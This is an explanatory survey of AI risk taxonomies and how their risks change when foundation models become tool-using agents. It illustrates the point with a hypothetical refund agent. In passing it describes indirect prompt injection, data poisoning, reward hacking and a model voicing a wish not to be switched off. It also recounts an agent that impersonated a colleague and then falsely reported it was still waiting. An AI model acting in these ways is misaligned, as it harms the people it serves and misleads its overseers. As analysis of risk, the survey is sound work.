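# Foundation-model risk taxonomies and how they carry over to AI agents

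## What a risk taxonomy is and what changes when a model becomes an agent

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The term dates from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), whose examples included GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks tolerably from written instructions, without explicit training for most of them. A risk taxonomy lists the ways such models might cause harm, each called an entry, and sorts them into categories by a stated rule. Researchers, companies and governments have published many risk taxonomies since 2021. When the early ones appeared, language models mostly took in text and produced text.

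The same models now also run inside agents, which use tools, keep records between tasks and work with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by a single feature, their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to. A risk taxonomy written for those earlier models may still apply to agents as it is, or it may rate some risks too low or omit others.

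### Hazards, risks and harms

The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A harm is the damage itself, such as an injury, lost money or a leaked medical record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that safety engineers also separate the hazard, a potential source of harm, from the hazardous event. Some harms are societal, meaning that they fall on groups, institutions or the environment and nobody can trace them to a single output or user.

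Published taxonomies often mix causes with effects. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives the example of the AI Risk Repository, a database of entries from earlier lists. One of its schemes sorts risks by domain, but one domain, AI system failures and limitations, can equally well count as causes. The paper proposes keeping separate lists of harms and risk sources. This distinction matters for agents because tools and memory add many new causes, such as a misdirected payment instruction, while the resulting harm is often an old one, such as lost money. Counting causes therefore produces a longer list of new entries than counting harms.

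The repository's other scheme follows a stated rule, which is to classify each risk by the entity that causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and its timing. The rule also helped expose entries that were not risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024) excluded 87 of 1,725 candidates that did not meet its definition of a risk, including one that read "Governance - Regulation" and did not explain how regulation itself was a risk.

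### The agent loop

A model on its own answers a request in one pass. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. This is the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop for taking successive steps. The meaning of "agent" also varies. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses the word for the model and its prompting and treats the harness separately. Bengio and colleagues use it for the whole system, which uses tools and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. The wider sense suits a discussion of risk better, because the tools and permissions in the scaffold determine how far the effects of an error can spread.

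A shop that receives emails about refunds could use a model in two ways. In the first, the model drafts a reply, and a member of staff reads it, corrects it, sends it and issues any refund through a separate payment system. In the second, the shop gives the same model, without retraining it, access to the order database, the payment system, an email account and a memory of earlier cases, and lets it settle claims by itself.

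Some systems fall between the two. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades systems from level 0 to level 3. Level 0 systems only make recommendations, level 1 systems act as copilots for a human operator, level 2 systems need approval at critical points, and level 3 systems work from start to finish with little or no human intervention. The drafting assistant is at level 1 and the full refund agent is at level 3. A version that needed a manager's approval before every payment would be at level 2. The same model can appear at any level because the levels measure a system's authority.

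Shahriar and colleagues also break the work of an agent into eight stages. Here they are for a customer whose kettle arrived cracked.

| Stage | What happens | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent parses the request and its standing instructions | It takes in the complaint and the shop's rules |
| Retrieval | It looks up relevant information | It fetches the order record and the refund policy |
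| Reasoning | It forms intermediate judgments | It concludes that the claim falls within the time limit |
| Planning | It breaks the goal into ordered steps | Pay the refund, write to the customer, file a note |
| Action selection | It picks a specific tool call | It picks the payment tool and fills in the order number and amount |
| Execution | The call runs in the outside world | The payment system receives the instruction |
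| Observation | The agent reads the result | A confirmation comes back, or an error, or nothing |
| Reflection | It checks its own work before finishing | It compares the sum it paid with the order |

Simple tool-using agents skip planning and reflection. Others repeat action selection, execution and observation many times within a single plan, and reflection can feed back into reasoning to start another cycle.

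Three parts of the system sit outside the loop and persist while it runs. Memory holds information between steps and sometimes between sessions. The tool interface carries out the agent's actions and returns the results. Where several agents share a job, a channel carries messages between them; the shop might, for instance, add a second agent that checks claims for fraud. Chen and colleagues point out that memory is independent of context length, the amount of text a model can attend to in one pass, since a system with a very long context may still start every session with nothing kept from earlier ones.

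### Unchanged, amplified and new entries

Shahriar and colleagues divide attacks on agents by origin. Inherited threats exist in the base model and carry over unchanged. Amplified threats also begin in the base model, but the scaffold makes them more effective. Agent-native threats have no counterpart in a model used alone. The same division works for accidents and other risks if one treats risk as likelihood times severity. A risk is unchanged when its likelihood and severity stay the same inside the agent, amplified when either grows, and new when the model alone has no version of it. IBM used the labels "amplified" and "new" in tables of agent risks that it published in March 2025.

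The definitions can count a risk as amplified even when its average cost falls, and they have no label for a risk that simply shrinks. As an invented example, suppose a mistake occurs in 2% of cases and costs $10 each time, or 20 cents per case on average. A scaffold that makes the model look up its facts halves the rate to 1%, but the mistake now leads directly to an action and costs $50, so the average rises to 50 cents and "amplified" is a fair description. If the cost had risen only to $15, the average would have fallen to 15 cents, but the risk would still count as amplified because one of the two factors went up.

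Few taxonomists have figures like these to multiply. Bengio and colleagues note that, for most risks, there is still little systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are. A label is therefore usually an expert's judgement about the direction of a change, and rarely a measurement of its size.

All three labels also compare agents with a baseline system, so they mean little unless the reader knows what that baseline is. In indirect prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in material that a system reads, such as a web page, and the system follows them. Shahriar and colleagues classify most injection attacks as agent-native (23 of the 36 labels they assigned) because indirect injections arrive through tool outputs, which a standalone model never reads. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, observe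 that chatbots with web search face the same attack. They say agents face a broader and more consequential form of it because agents draw on more sources with less oversight and can act on a planted instruction immediately.

The two accounts are compatible because the entry is new compared with a plain chatbot and amplified compared with a chatbot that has search. The second comparison will usually be more informative, since few organisations considering an agent would otherwise use a model with no outside connections.

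Other parts of AI safety already include the baseline in the definition. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. An uplift study compares how people perform a task with an AI system and with an alternative such as ordinary internet access. The refund agent has at least three possible baselines: the model alone, the model with a clerk who checks its drafts, and a clerk with no AI. Clerks also make mistakes, so the choice of baseline could change the label.

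### How errors add up over many steps

A risk can grow because an agent takes more steps, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each step independently has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that every step succeeds is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 39.5%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

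The result is very sensitive to the failure rate. At 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps falls to about 4.9%, and it takes 693 steps for that chance to reach 50%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The paper concludes, optimistically, that when accuracy is already high, small gains let a model complete much longer tasks.

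The same arithmetic applies to a person who asks a chatbot fifty questions, but that person can check each answer before relying on it. A level 3 agent builds each step on the previous one with nobody watching. A baseline therefore needs to specify the unit of comparison, such as a step or a task, as well as the system. The agent may be no worse than the model per step but much worse per task.

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects itself. Real agents violate both assumptions, which is why Wang and colleagues call the formula "only a baseline".

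First, an agent's errors are correlated. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how a small early error, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, stays in an agent's working state, where later steps reuse it as if it were correct. If the refund agent pulls up the wrong order at the start, the amount, the email and the note on file will be consistent with one another but wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a case from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

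Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still correct by turn 15. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including the larger models. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. That is good news for newer agents, but it does not solve the problem of the wrong order, because a model can reason correctly from a false record.

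Correlation can also lower the total. Suppose the 1% average arises because the model fails at every step of one case in a hundred and at no step of the others. The chance of at least one failure in a 50-step task is then 1%, not 39.5%, but a task that fails does so at all 50 steps. If accuracy instead starts at 99% and declines as the record of the task grows longer, 39.5% is too low.

The other assumption fails because agents sometimes notice and repair their errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much this could matter with a simple model that uses illustrative rather than measured probabilities. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance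 of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

The evidence on actual repair is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, these figures help describe how repair fails but cannot show how often it succeeds.

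Some errors also cannot be undone by the time anyone notices them. The refund agent can correct its own notes but cannot unsend an email. If the payment system's confirmation goes missing, the agent cannot tell from that alone whether the money has left, and a second attempt may pay the customer twice. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials.

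## The first lists of language-model risks, 2021 to 2023

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. Later lists for companies and regulators reused many of its categories. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and three also had university affiliations.

"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" (2022) draws on research in AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender, linguistics, natural language processing, and the relations between technology and society. It also uses news reports and analyses by civil society organisations, and includes some risks from its researchers' own experience. It labels a risk "observed" if it was already well documented, and "anticipated" if more analysis was needed to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances.

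| Area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and social groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | Spreading false or misleading information; material harm from poor information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to act unethically or illegally | None |
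| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes that an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity promotes | Overreliance on systems that seem human; exploiting users' trust, nudging or manipulating them |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental cost of running models; unequal access to the benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies |

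The areas differ in how the harm arises. Discrimination and toxicity arise when a model faithfully reproduces its training text, including its prejudices. Abid, Farooqi and Zou, for example, found that GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. Information hazards involve true statements, as when the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class-action lawsuit against its maker.

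Language models can produce misinformation because they learn which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may be false. Even a model that had seen only the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" could find "Leila owns a cat" plausible. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate how this could injure someone with an invented user who describes a sudden headache, nausea and double vision, which are possible signs of an aneurysm. The model replies that the user is probably just hungover. They also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the more accurate model.

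For malicious use, the paper gives the example of a model that writes to a woman as if it were her relative and suggests a shared birthday present, as a first step towards getting her bank details. For human-computer interaction, it cites an experiment by Ischen and colleagues in which people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. The last area covers broader economic and environmental effects. For instance, customer service staff might lose their jobs, or spend their days checking a model's output at a faster pace and with less autonomy.

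The list covered the risks of running a model and, by design, mostly left out those of training it, such as poor conditions for the workers who label data. It also excluded risks specific to one application, risks from models that combine language with vision or robotics, and risks that depended on capabilities several years away.

### The 2022 revision

Six months later, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) revised the list in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* and described their method differently. They first held horizon-scanning workshops, in which DeepMind researchers from several disciplines tried to identify existing risks and ones that had not yet appeared. They then reviewed the literature to understand the risks better and check for gaps.

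The paper was now organized around the split between observed and anticipated risks. Observed risks were those with evidence from language models themselves, and the paper discussed that evidence and possible remedies for each. Anticipated risks, which were judged likely enough to deserve attention, got shorter treatment. The paper still gave the total as 21, but its headings named 20, ten of each kind. The revised list merged the entries on private and sensitive information, combined two misinformation entries, and made manipulation a separate entry.

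Disinformation also moved from "anticipated" to "observed", although the 2021 report had already cited all the works in the new paragraph of evidence. Unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from "observed" to "anticipated". The boundary between the two labels was therefore partly a matter of judgement. An observed risk may also be rare or mild, so the label gives no baseline for measuring whether an agent makes the risk worse.

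### What "agent" meant in 2021

Weidinger and colleagues used the word "agent" in a narrower sense than it has now. An appendix to the 2021 report defines language agents as machine learning systems that can output only natural-language text, and conversational agents as language agents optimised for dialogue. The shop's drafting assistant is a language agent by this definition, but the refund agent is not, because it can move money. The appendix to the 2022 version does not define language agents.

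Most of the 21 risks need a person to complete the harm, for example by believing false medical advice or sending a scam email. The report does anticipate coding tools that need less and less human correction, and it cites an experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which two negotiating programs learned to deceive without being designed to. But no entry covers a model that acts through tools by itself, or harms that arise from several agents working together.

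The 2022 revision does mention tool use, but only as a remedy. It describes WebGPT, a model that searched the internet and cited what it found, as a way to reduce false statements. A year later, researchers studying agents used the same system as an example of growing agency. Both descriptions are reasonable, since web access can correct a model's facts and also expose it to indirect prompt injection.

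### Defects that many systems share

The drafting assistant and the refund agent use the same model, so a fault in the model could affect both. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned more generally that everything developers build by adapting a foundation model inherits its defects. The report had 114 authors and was organised by a research centre at Stanford University. Different groups wrote its sections, which cover the uses and technology of foundation models as well as their dangers.

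A foundation model is useful because it can do many tasks, so many organisations will adopt it, including for decisions about people's lives. People who once faced a variety of decision-makers may then face similar judgements everywhere. On this argument, developers of foundation models owe a greater duty of care than other developers, because their design choices have such wide effects.

An invented example shows why this differs from an ordinary error rate. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten. In both cases, a suitable applicant who applies to all ten is wrongly rejected once on average and each employer's error rate is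 10%, so the harm is visible only when someone compares decisions across the employers.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives some evidence for this concern, finding that sharing training data appeared to make outcomes more uniform across systems. The paper also gives an economic reason to expect developers to share models, since models cost so much to build that reuse is the only way to spread the expense. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) extends the concern to methods. If everyone uses the same architecture and software tools, alternatives become harder to build, even for a developer who trains a separate model.

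The warning is easy to overstate, however. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* calls for research into how far shared training causes uniform failures, and acknowledges that developers might remove a behaviour each time they adapt the model. The paper also uses "inherited" in a weaker sense than later classifications of agent risks, which use it for risks that carry over unchanged. Two systems can inherit the same defect and still pose different risks. If the model misreads refund dates, a member of staff may correct the error in a draft, while the refund agent may issue a payment based on it.

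### Starting from agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, approached the subject from the other direction, by asking what makes a system agentic and what harms might follow. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it as four characteristics increase, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so
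- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period

Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and take the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot may run for a long time without an operator, but it has no agency in this sense because it works within fixed limits and affects only its intended product. In the shop example, access to the payment system increases directness of impact, and an instruction simply to "settle claims" increases underspecification. The four levels of authority that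 Shahriar and colleagues later proposed correspond mostly to directness of impact.

Chan and colleagues anticipated several kinds of harm, including systemic and delayed harms. These spread through society and take time to appear, often as the sum of decisions that each look trivial. Their examples include rent-setting software, which may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the US, and recommender systems trained to maximise measures such as long-term engagement. This training gives a recommender system an incentive to change what its users want if the change makes them easier to keep.

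A second group of harms concerns power. People might hand important decisions to agentic systems deliberately, or gradually as separate organisations each delegate a little more. Each organisation might consider the overall loss of control too small to worry about. Power might also concentrate among the developers, executives and investors who control the systems, since large companies can best afford to build them.

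The paper also considers behaviour that could lead to harms nobody has yet identified. One source is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. For example, an AI system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Another source is the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as money or influence, which help with almost any other goal. Perez and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards, could make a language model express such goals more often, including a wish to avoid being switched off. Chan and colleagues caution that expressing a goal is different from acting on it.

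In 2023 all this was largely a forecast. The evidence came from rents, recommender systems, a video game and a model's stated preferences, and little of it involved language models doing real work with tools. The rent case suggests that an algorithm can cause diffuse harm, but it doesn't show that more agency makes the harm worse. Still, there was reason to expect language models to do such work soon. AutoGPT already chained together calls to GPT-4 to pursue a goal on a user's computer, and ChatGPT plug-ins connected to Gmail and a web browser.

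One objection to this work is that calling software an agent lets its makers avoid blame. Chan and colleagues reply that an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes, and that agency in their sense does not shift moral responsibility from people to machines. They think denying the agency of these systems would make it harder to notice when people were giving up control. Another objection is that predicting more agentic systems makes them seem inevitable. They answer that people can campaign to ban some uses while preparing in case the campaign fails.

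### Did the 2021 list miss these harms?

Comparing the two papers gives a mixed answer.

| Harm or cause in Chan and colleagues | Closest match in the 2021 list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic and delayed harm | Inequality, environmental cost, loss of trust in shared information | Present |
| Manipulation in pursuit of a long-term target | Exploiting trust, nudging or manipulation | Present, but only as anticipated |
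| Concentration of power | Inequality and unequal access to benefits | Under-weighted |
| Society handing over control | Individual users relying too much on a chatbot | Missing at the scale of society |
| Reward hacking | None | Missing as a cause |
| Instrumental goals | None | Missing |

The 2021 report goes further on some of these points than its headings suggest. It compares conversational agents with recommender systems and warns that the agents could encourage excessive use. It also describes a feedback loop in which models repeat certain social norms, people adopt the wording, and the next models learn from what those people write. The report lists this harm under exclusionary norms, although it is also systemic and delayed.

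Concentration of power is a clearer gap. Weidinger and colleagues ask who will benefit from language models but have no entry for who will control them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had already discussed the issue the same year.

The report omits instrumental goals because its scope excludes risks that depend on much more advanced capabilities. It refers readers to the AI safety literature for those risks.

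The lists omit reward hacking as a cause of harm, but they cover the harm it can lead to. Suppose the shop scores its refund agent by the number of complaints it closes. The agent could raise its score by paying every claim, valid or not, and the shop would lose money.

Comparing entries one by one also misses a change that affects many of them. In the 2021 list, bad advice does material harm when somebody follows it, so a sceptical reader is a safeguard. That safeguard disappears as directness of impact increases. Much of what Chan and colleagues describe is therefore an amplified form of the risks from a model used alone. The strongest candidates for new entries are the causes that depend on a system pursuing goals.

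### Who is harmed, and how

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) make a different criticism in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They argue that taxonomies are useful for surveying a field but too broad for judging a particular product. False information may pose a high risk when someone asks a model about politics but a low risk when someone is writing fiction. A general entry for "misinformation" covers both cases without specifying who would be harmed, how, or under what conditions.

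Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues made a related argument in *Mapping the individual, social and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), after reviewing 167 papers. They think risk depends on context and on who is assessing it. If hiring software makes racially biased recommendations, civil society groups may see a violation of rights while the company sees a threat to its reputation. Harm also depends on existing inequalities and on how parts of a person's identity combine. They proposed 14 categories of their own, grouped by whether the effects fall on individuals, society or the biosphere.

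The criticism fits the 2021 list better than it fits the text around it. Weidinger and colleagues discuss caste in India and speakers of African American English, and note that outsiders may not recognise a local stereotype without long fieldwork. They also say that affected communities are hard to identify before anyone has chosen a product or its users. But they deliberately leave out application-specific risks, and acknowledge that the work came from within one organisation and needs more perspectives, including those of affected communities.

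Derczynski and colleagues proposed risk cards to connect general lists of risks with particular uses. Each card documents one risk and places it in existing taxonomies, including the 2021 list of 21 risks. It lists the types of people and organisations at risk and the harm each could suffer, gives evidence or a realistic scenario, and states the conditions under which the harm would occur. It also includes a sample prompt and a harmful output. Anyone can add or edit cards, and an assessor picks those relevant to a given product.

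A card could capture part of the difference between a model and an agent. On a card for mistakes about the shop's refund policy, the assessor would have to write down how the customer and the shop could lose money with each system. A member of staff has to overlook the drafting assistant's mistake, whereas the refund agent's mistake only has to reach the payment system. A taxonomy, by contrast, would file both cases under the same heading.

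The sample prompt and output suit agents less well. A single exchange can show a slur or a leaked address, but an agent's harm may come from twenty tool calls that each look normal, or from a false note it saved to memory weeks earlier. A useful card for an agent would need to record the sequence of actions, the agent's permissions and the state of the system.

Examining each product more closely does not solve the problem of shared defects either. The ten employers could all fill in their cards carefully and record the same 10% error rate. But they would not know that all ten had rejected the same applicants unless they compared names.

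## Lists for companies and regulators, and the attempt to merge them, 2023 to 2024

The early lists came from researchers. In 2024 a company and a government agency published lists for organisations deciding whether and how to use foundation models, and a research group tried to merge the existing lists.

### IBM's three labels

IBM's *Foundation models* (2024) lists 49 risks that a business might face when it builds or uses a foundation model. A working group of the company's AI Ethics Board wrote it and sorted the risks in two ways.

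One way to group the risks separates input risks, which concern a model's training data and prompts, from output risks, which concern what the model generates. A third group, "challenges", covers everything else, such as legal liability, lost jobs and carbon emissions.

IBM's board also compared foundation models with the previous generation of AI, such as software that classifies photographs or scores loan applications. It labeled a risk traditional if earlier AI systems already posed it, amplified if it was known but foundation models intensify it, and new if it arises from foundation models themselves. For both amplified and new risks, the board pointed mainly to the models' ability to generate content. Later authors used almost the same labels for agents, but compared them with foundation models instead of older AI.

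Data poisoning and decision bias are traditional risks. In data poisoning, an attacker adds corrupted samples to the training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Decision bias occurs when a model's output leads the people using it to favour one group unfairly. IBM's example is the 2018 Gender Shades study, which tested commercial software for classifying faces by gender. The software misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

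The amplified entries include misplaced trust, where people rely on a model's suggestions too much or too little, and imitating real people without their consent. Impersonation existed before AI, but in early 2024 robocalls used an AI-generated copy of the US president's voice to discourage people from voting in a state primary.

IBM classes hallucination, the generation of false content, as a new risk. It cites a lawyer who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it said they were. The court sanctioned him. Disclosing confidential data in a prompt is also a new risk. For example, a Samsung employee accidentally leaked the company's source code to ChatGPT.

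| Label | Input | Output | Challenges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Amplified | 8 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| New | 5 | 12 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 19 | 17 | 13 | 49 |

Most of the output entries are new, but only about a quarter of the input entries are. The definitions make this likely, since older AI mostly sorted or scored things and produced very little text.

The totals also depend on where the board divided a chain of events. It labelled biased training data as an amplified risk, biased output as new, and a biased decision as traditional. But biased data can lead to biased text and then to a biased decision, so a single case of discrimination could carry all three labels. The board also labelled "spreading disinformation" as new, but the effect of misinformation and disinformation on human agency as amplified. "Amplified" seems better for both, because propaganda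 is much older than language models. Weidinger and colleagues had described the same risk as disinformation becoming cheaper and more effective.

A label can also go out of date quickly. Suppose the shop first used a simple program that accepted or rejected refund claims, then replaced it with the drafting assistant. Invented refund rules would be a new risk, because the old program wrote nothing. If the shop then switches to the refund agent, an invented rule can lead directly to a payment, so the risk is amplified compared with the assistant. Anyone who copied the label "new" from IBM's table into an assessment of the agent would be using the wrong baseline, the old program instead of the assistant.

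IBM wrote its list for businesses, and this affected what it counted as a risk. The board gave a reason for concern beside each entry, very often that a company could face fines, a damaged reputation or disrupted operations. One entry, "data transfer", is the risk that the law may stop a company from moving data it wants for training. People whose data the law protects would probably not call that a risk. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argued that risk depends partly on who is assessing it.

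IBM later turned the taxonomy into an interactive website, the Risk Atlas. The company's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* describes a questionnaire used to identify the entries relevant to a particular use, so that the person responsible can assess them. This partly answers the objection that general lists are too broad for judging a product, although the entries remain general.

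### NIST's twelve risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. An executive order by President Biden then directed NIST to write a companion for generative AI. NIST published this companion, the Generative AI Profile, as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It defines 12 risks.

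| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for such weapons |
| Confabulation | Confident but false content, which many people call hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats and incitement; advice to commit crimes or self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or re-identification of personal data |
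| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that models need for training and operation |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Amplified prejudice, worse performance for some groups, outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, avoiding it, treating it as human or becoming attached to it |
| Information integrity | Easier production of content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns |
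| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and more ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Easier copying of protected work; exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Easier production of such images, including child sexual abuse material |
| Value chain and component integration | Data or components from other suppliers that nobody can trace or has vetted properly |

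NIST's list includes only risks that are "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI. This test combines IBM's new and amplified categories and leaves out the traditional one. NIST did not state whether each risk was unique or exacerbated, but six of the 12 definitions begin with "eased" or "lowered", as in lowered barriers to cyberattacks. These six describe things that people could already do and that generative AI makes easier, so they fit "amplified" better than "new".

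NIST noted that AI can intensify the risks of traditional software, and that generative AI can in turn intensify the risks of AI. The later comparison between models and agents adds a third step to this series.

NIST was also unusually open about baselines, explaining in a footnote that harm presumes a scenario that the harmful factor makes worse. When the harm is a disparity between groups, people may disagree about what that scenario should be. For example, a hypothetical speech system that understands 95% of one group's speech and 80% of another's might still help both, compared with having no system. For disparities, the agency therefore chose examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI.

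NIST included only risks that already had some empirical evidence and excluded speculative risks of more advanced future systems. The entry on weapons fits this rule poorly. NIST's discussion of it begins with what generative AI may do "in the future" and cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. NIST also says that some of the capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools. The severity of such an attack may justify the entry, but NIST's stated criterion was empirical evidence.

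### What changed during the consultation

A public working group that advised NIST discussed governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. The profile's suggested actions mostly address these four topics, so the profile could list a risk outside them but give little practical advice on it.

NIST published a first draft on 29 April 2024 and accepted comments until 2 June. It asked whether to sort the 12 risks into technical faults, human misuse and effects on society. In the final version, it kept a single list and offered the three groups in a footnote as one possible arrangement. Data privacy appears in all three groups, so a strict division would have been difficult.

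The draft defined human-AI configuration more broadly, to include goals that developers had specified badly, "misalignment", and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The July version removed these and kept only the ways people misjudge or become attached to AI. It also added the rule against speculative risks to the list's introduction, which may explain the change. The deletion matters for agents because a badly specified goal that might make a chatbot give an unhelpful answer can make a refund agent pay out the shop's money.

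### How the MIT repository found its documents

By 2024 there were enough lists for researchers to study the lists themselves. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built *The AI risk repository* from a systematic review, in which researchers set the rules for finding and selecting studies in advance so that others can check them.

In April 2024 the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to mention AI and include a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and one such as "risk" or "harm". To be included, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and apply to more than one industry and place. The team excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one category of risk. It added the single-category rule and one other exclusion rule after registering its plan.

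Two people did the first screening. They tested the rules on the same 23 articles and agreed on 21. They then used software that learns from a screener's decisions and puts the papers most likely to be relevant first, so that nobody has to read all the rest.

As a safeguard, the team had named four key papers that the software should find. When the screeners reached 50 irrelevant papers in a row, one of the four was still several thousand places down the queue. The team attributed this to a bug and switched to another ranking model, which put the missing paper among its first two suggestions. The safeguard worked in this case, but a relevant paper that nobody had named in advance could have stayed far down the queue.

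The team also followed references and citations, and asked the included documents' authors and other experts what was missing. The search found only 21 of the first 43 documents in the database, while 13 came from references and citations and 9 from experts.

Five members of the team then copied the risks into a spreadsheet in the original authors' words, with page numbers. They worked individually and met to settle difficult cases. The team acknowledges that having two people extract and classify every risk would have reduced the chance of error or bias.

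### How it built two taxonomies

The team organised the results using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose the existing taxonomy that best suits their purpose and try to sort a sample of entries into it. They then look for patterns among the entries that do not fit, revise the categories and try again with another sample.

One taxonomy was not enough because some lists described causes and others described outcomes. For example, "diffusion of responsibility" could lead to many kinds of harm, while "noisy training data" is much more specific, and neither fits under the other. The team therefore built two taxonomies and placed each risk in both where possible.

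The causal taxonomy began with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". It listed eight pathways by combining two points in time, before and after deployment, with four origins of the danger: people acting on purpose, people making a mistake, the environment, and the AI system itself. When the team's coders tried to apply these pathways, they found "cause" too vague because it seemed to include intention and timing as well. They replaced it with the actor responsible, later renamed "entity". Partly because one document mentioned aliens, they also needed an "other" option.

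After three rounds, the scheme classified risks by entity, intention and timing. In the current database, authors attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to people, with the rest unclear or due to something else. The MIT team cautions that this division is a simplification, because many risks arise from interactions between people and AI systems. Agents make the division harder to apply. If the refund agent pays a false claim, the cause could be the agent's error, the customer's lie or the shop's decision to let the agent pay without approval.

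For the domain taxonomy, the team started from the six areas in the 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. That paper and its companions were among the most cited in the review, and its categories were among the most comprehensive even though it covered only language models. Three kinds of risk most often failed to fit:

- failures and limitations of AI systems, including systems that pursue the wrong goals
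- security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems
- competition between developers, and failures of governance

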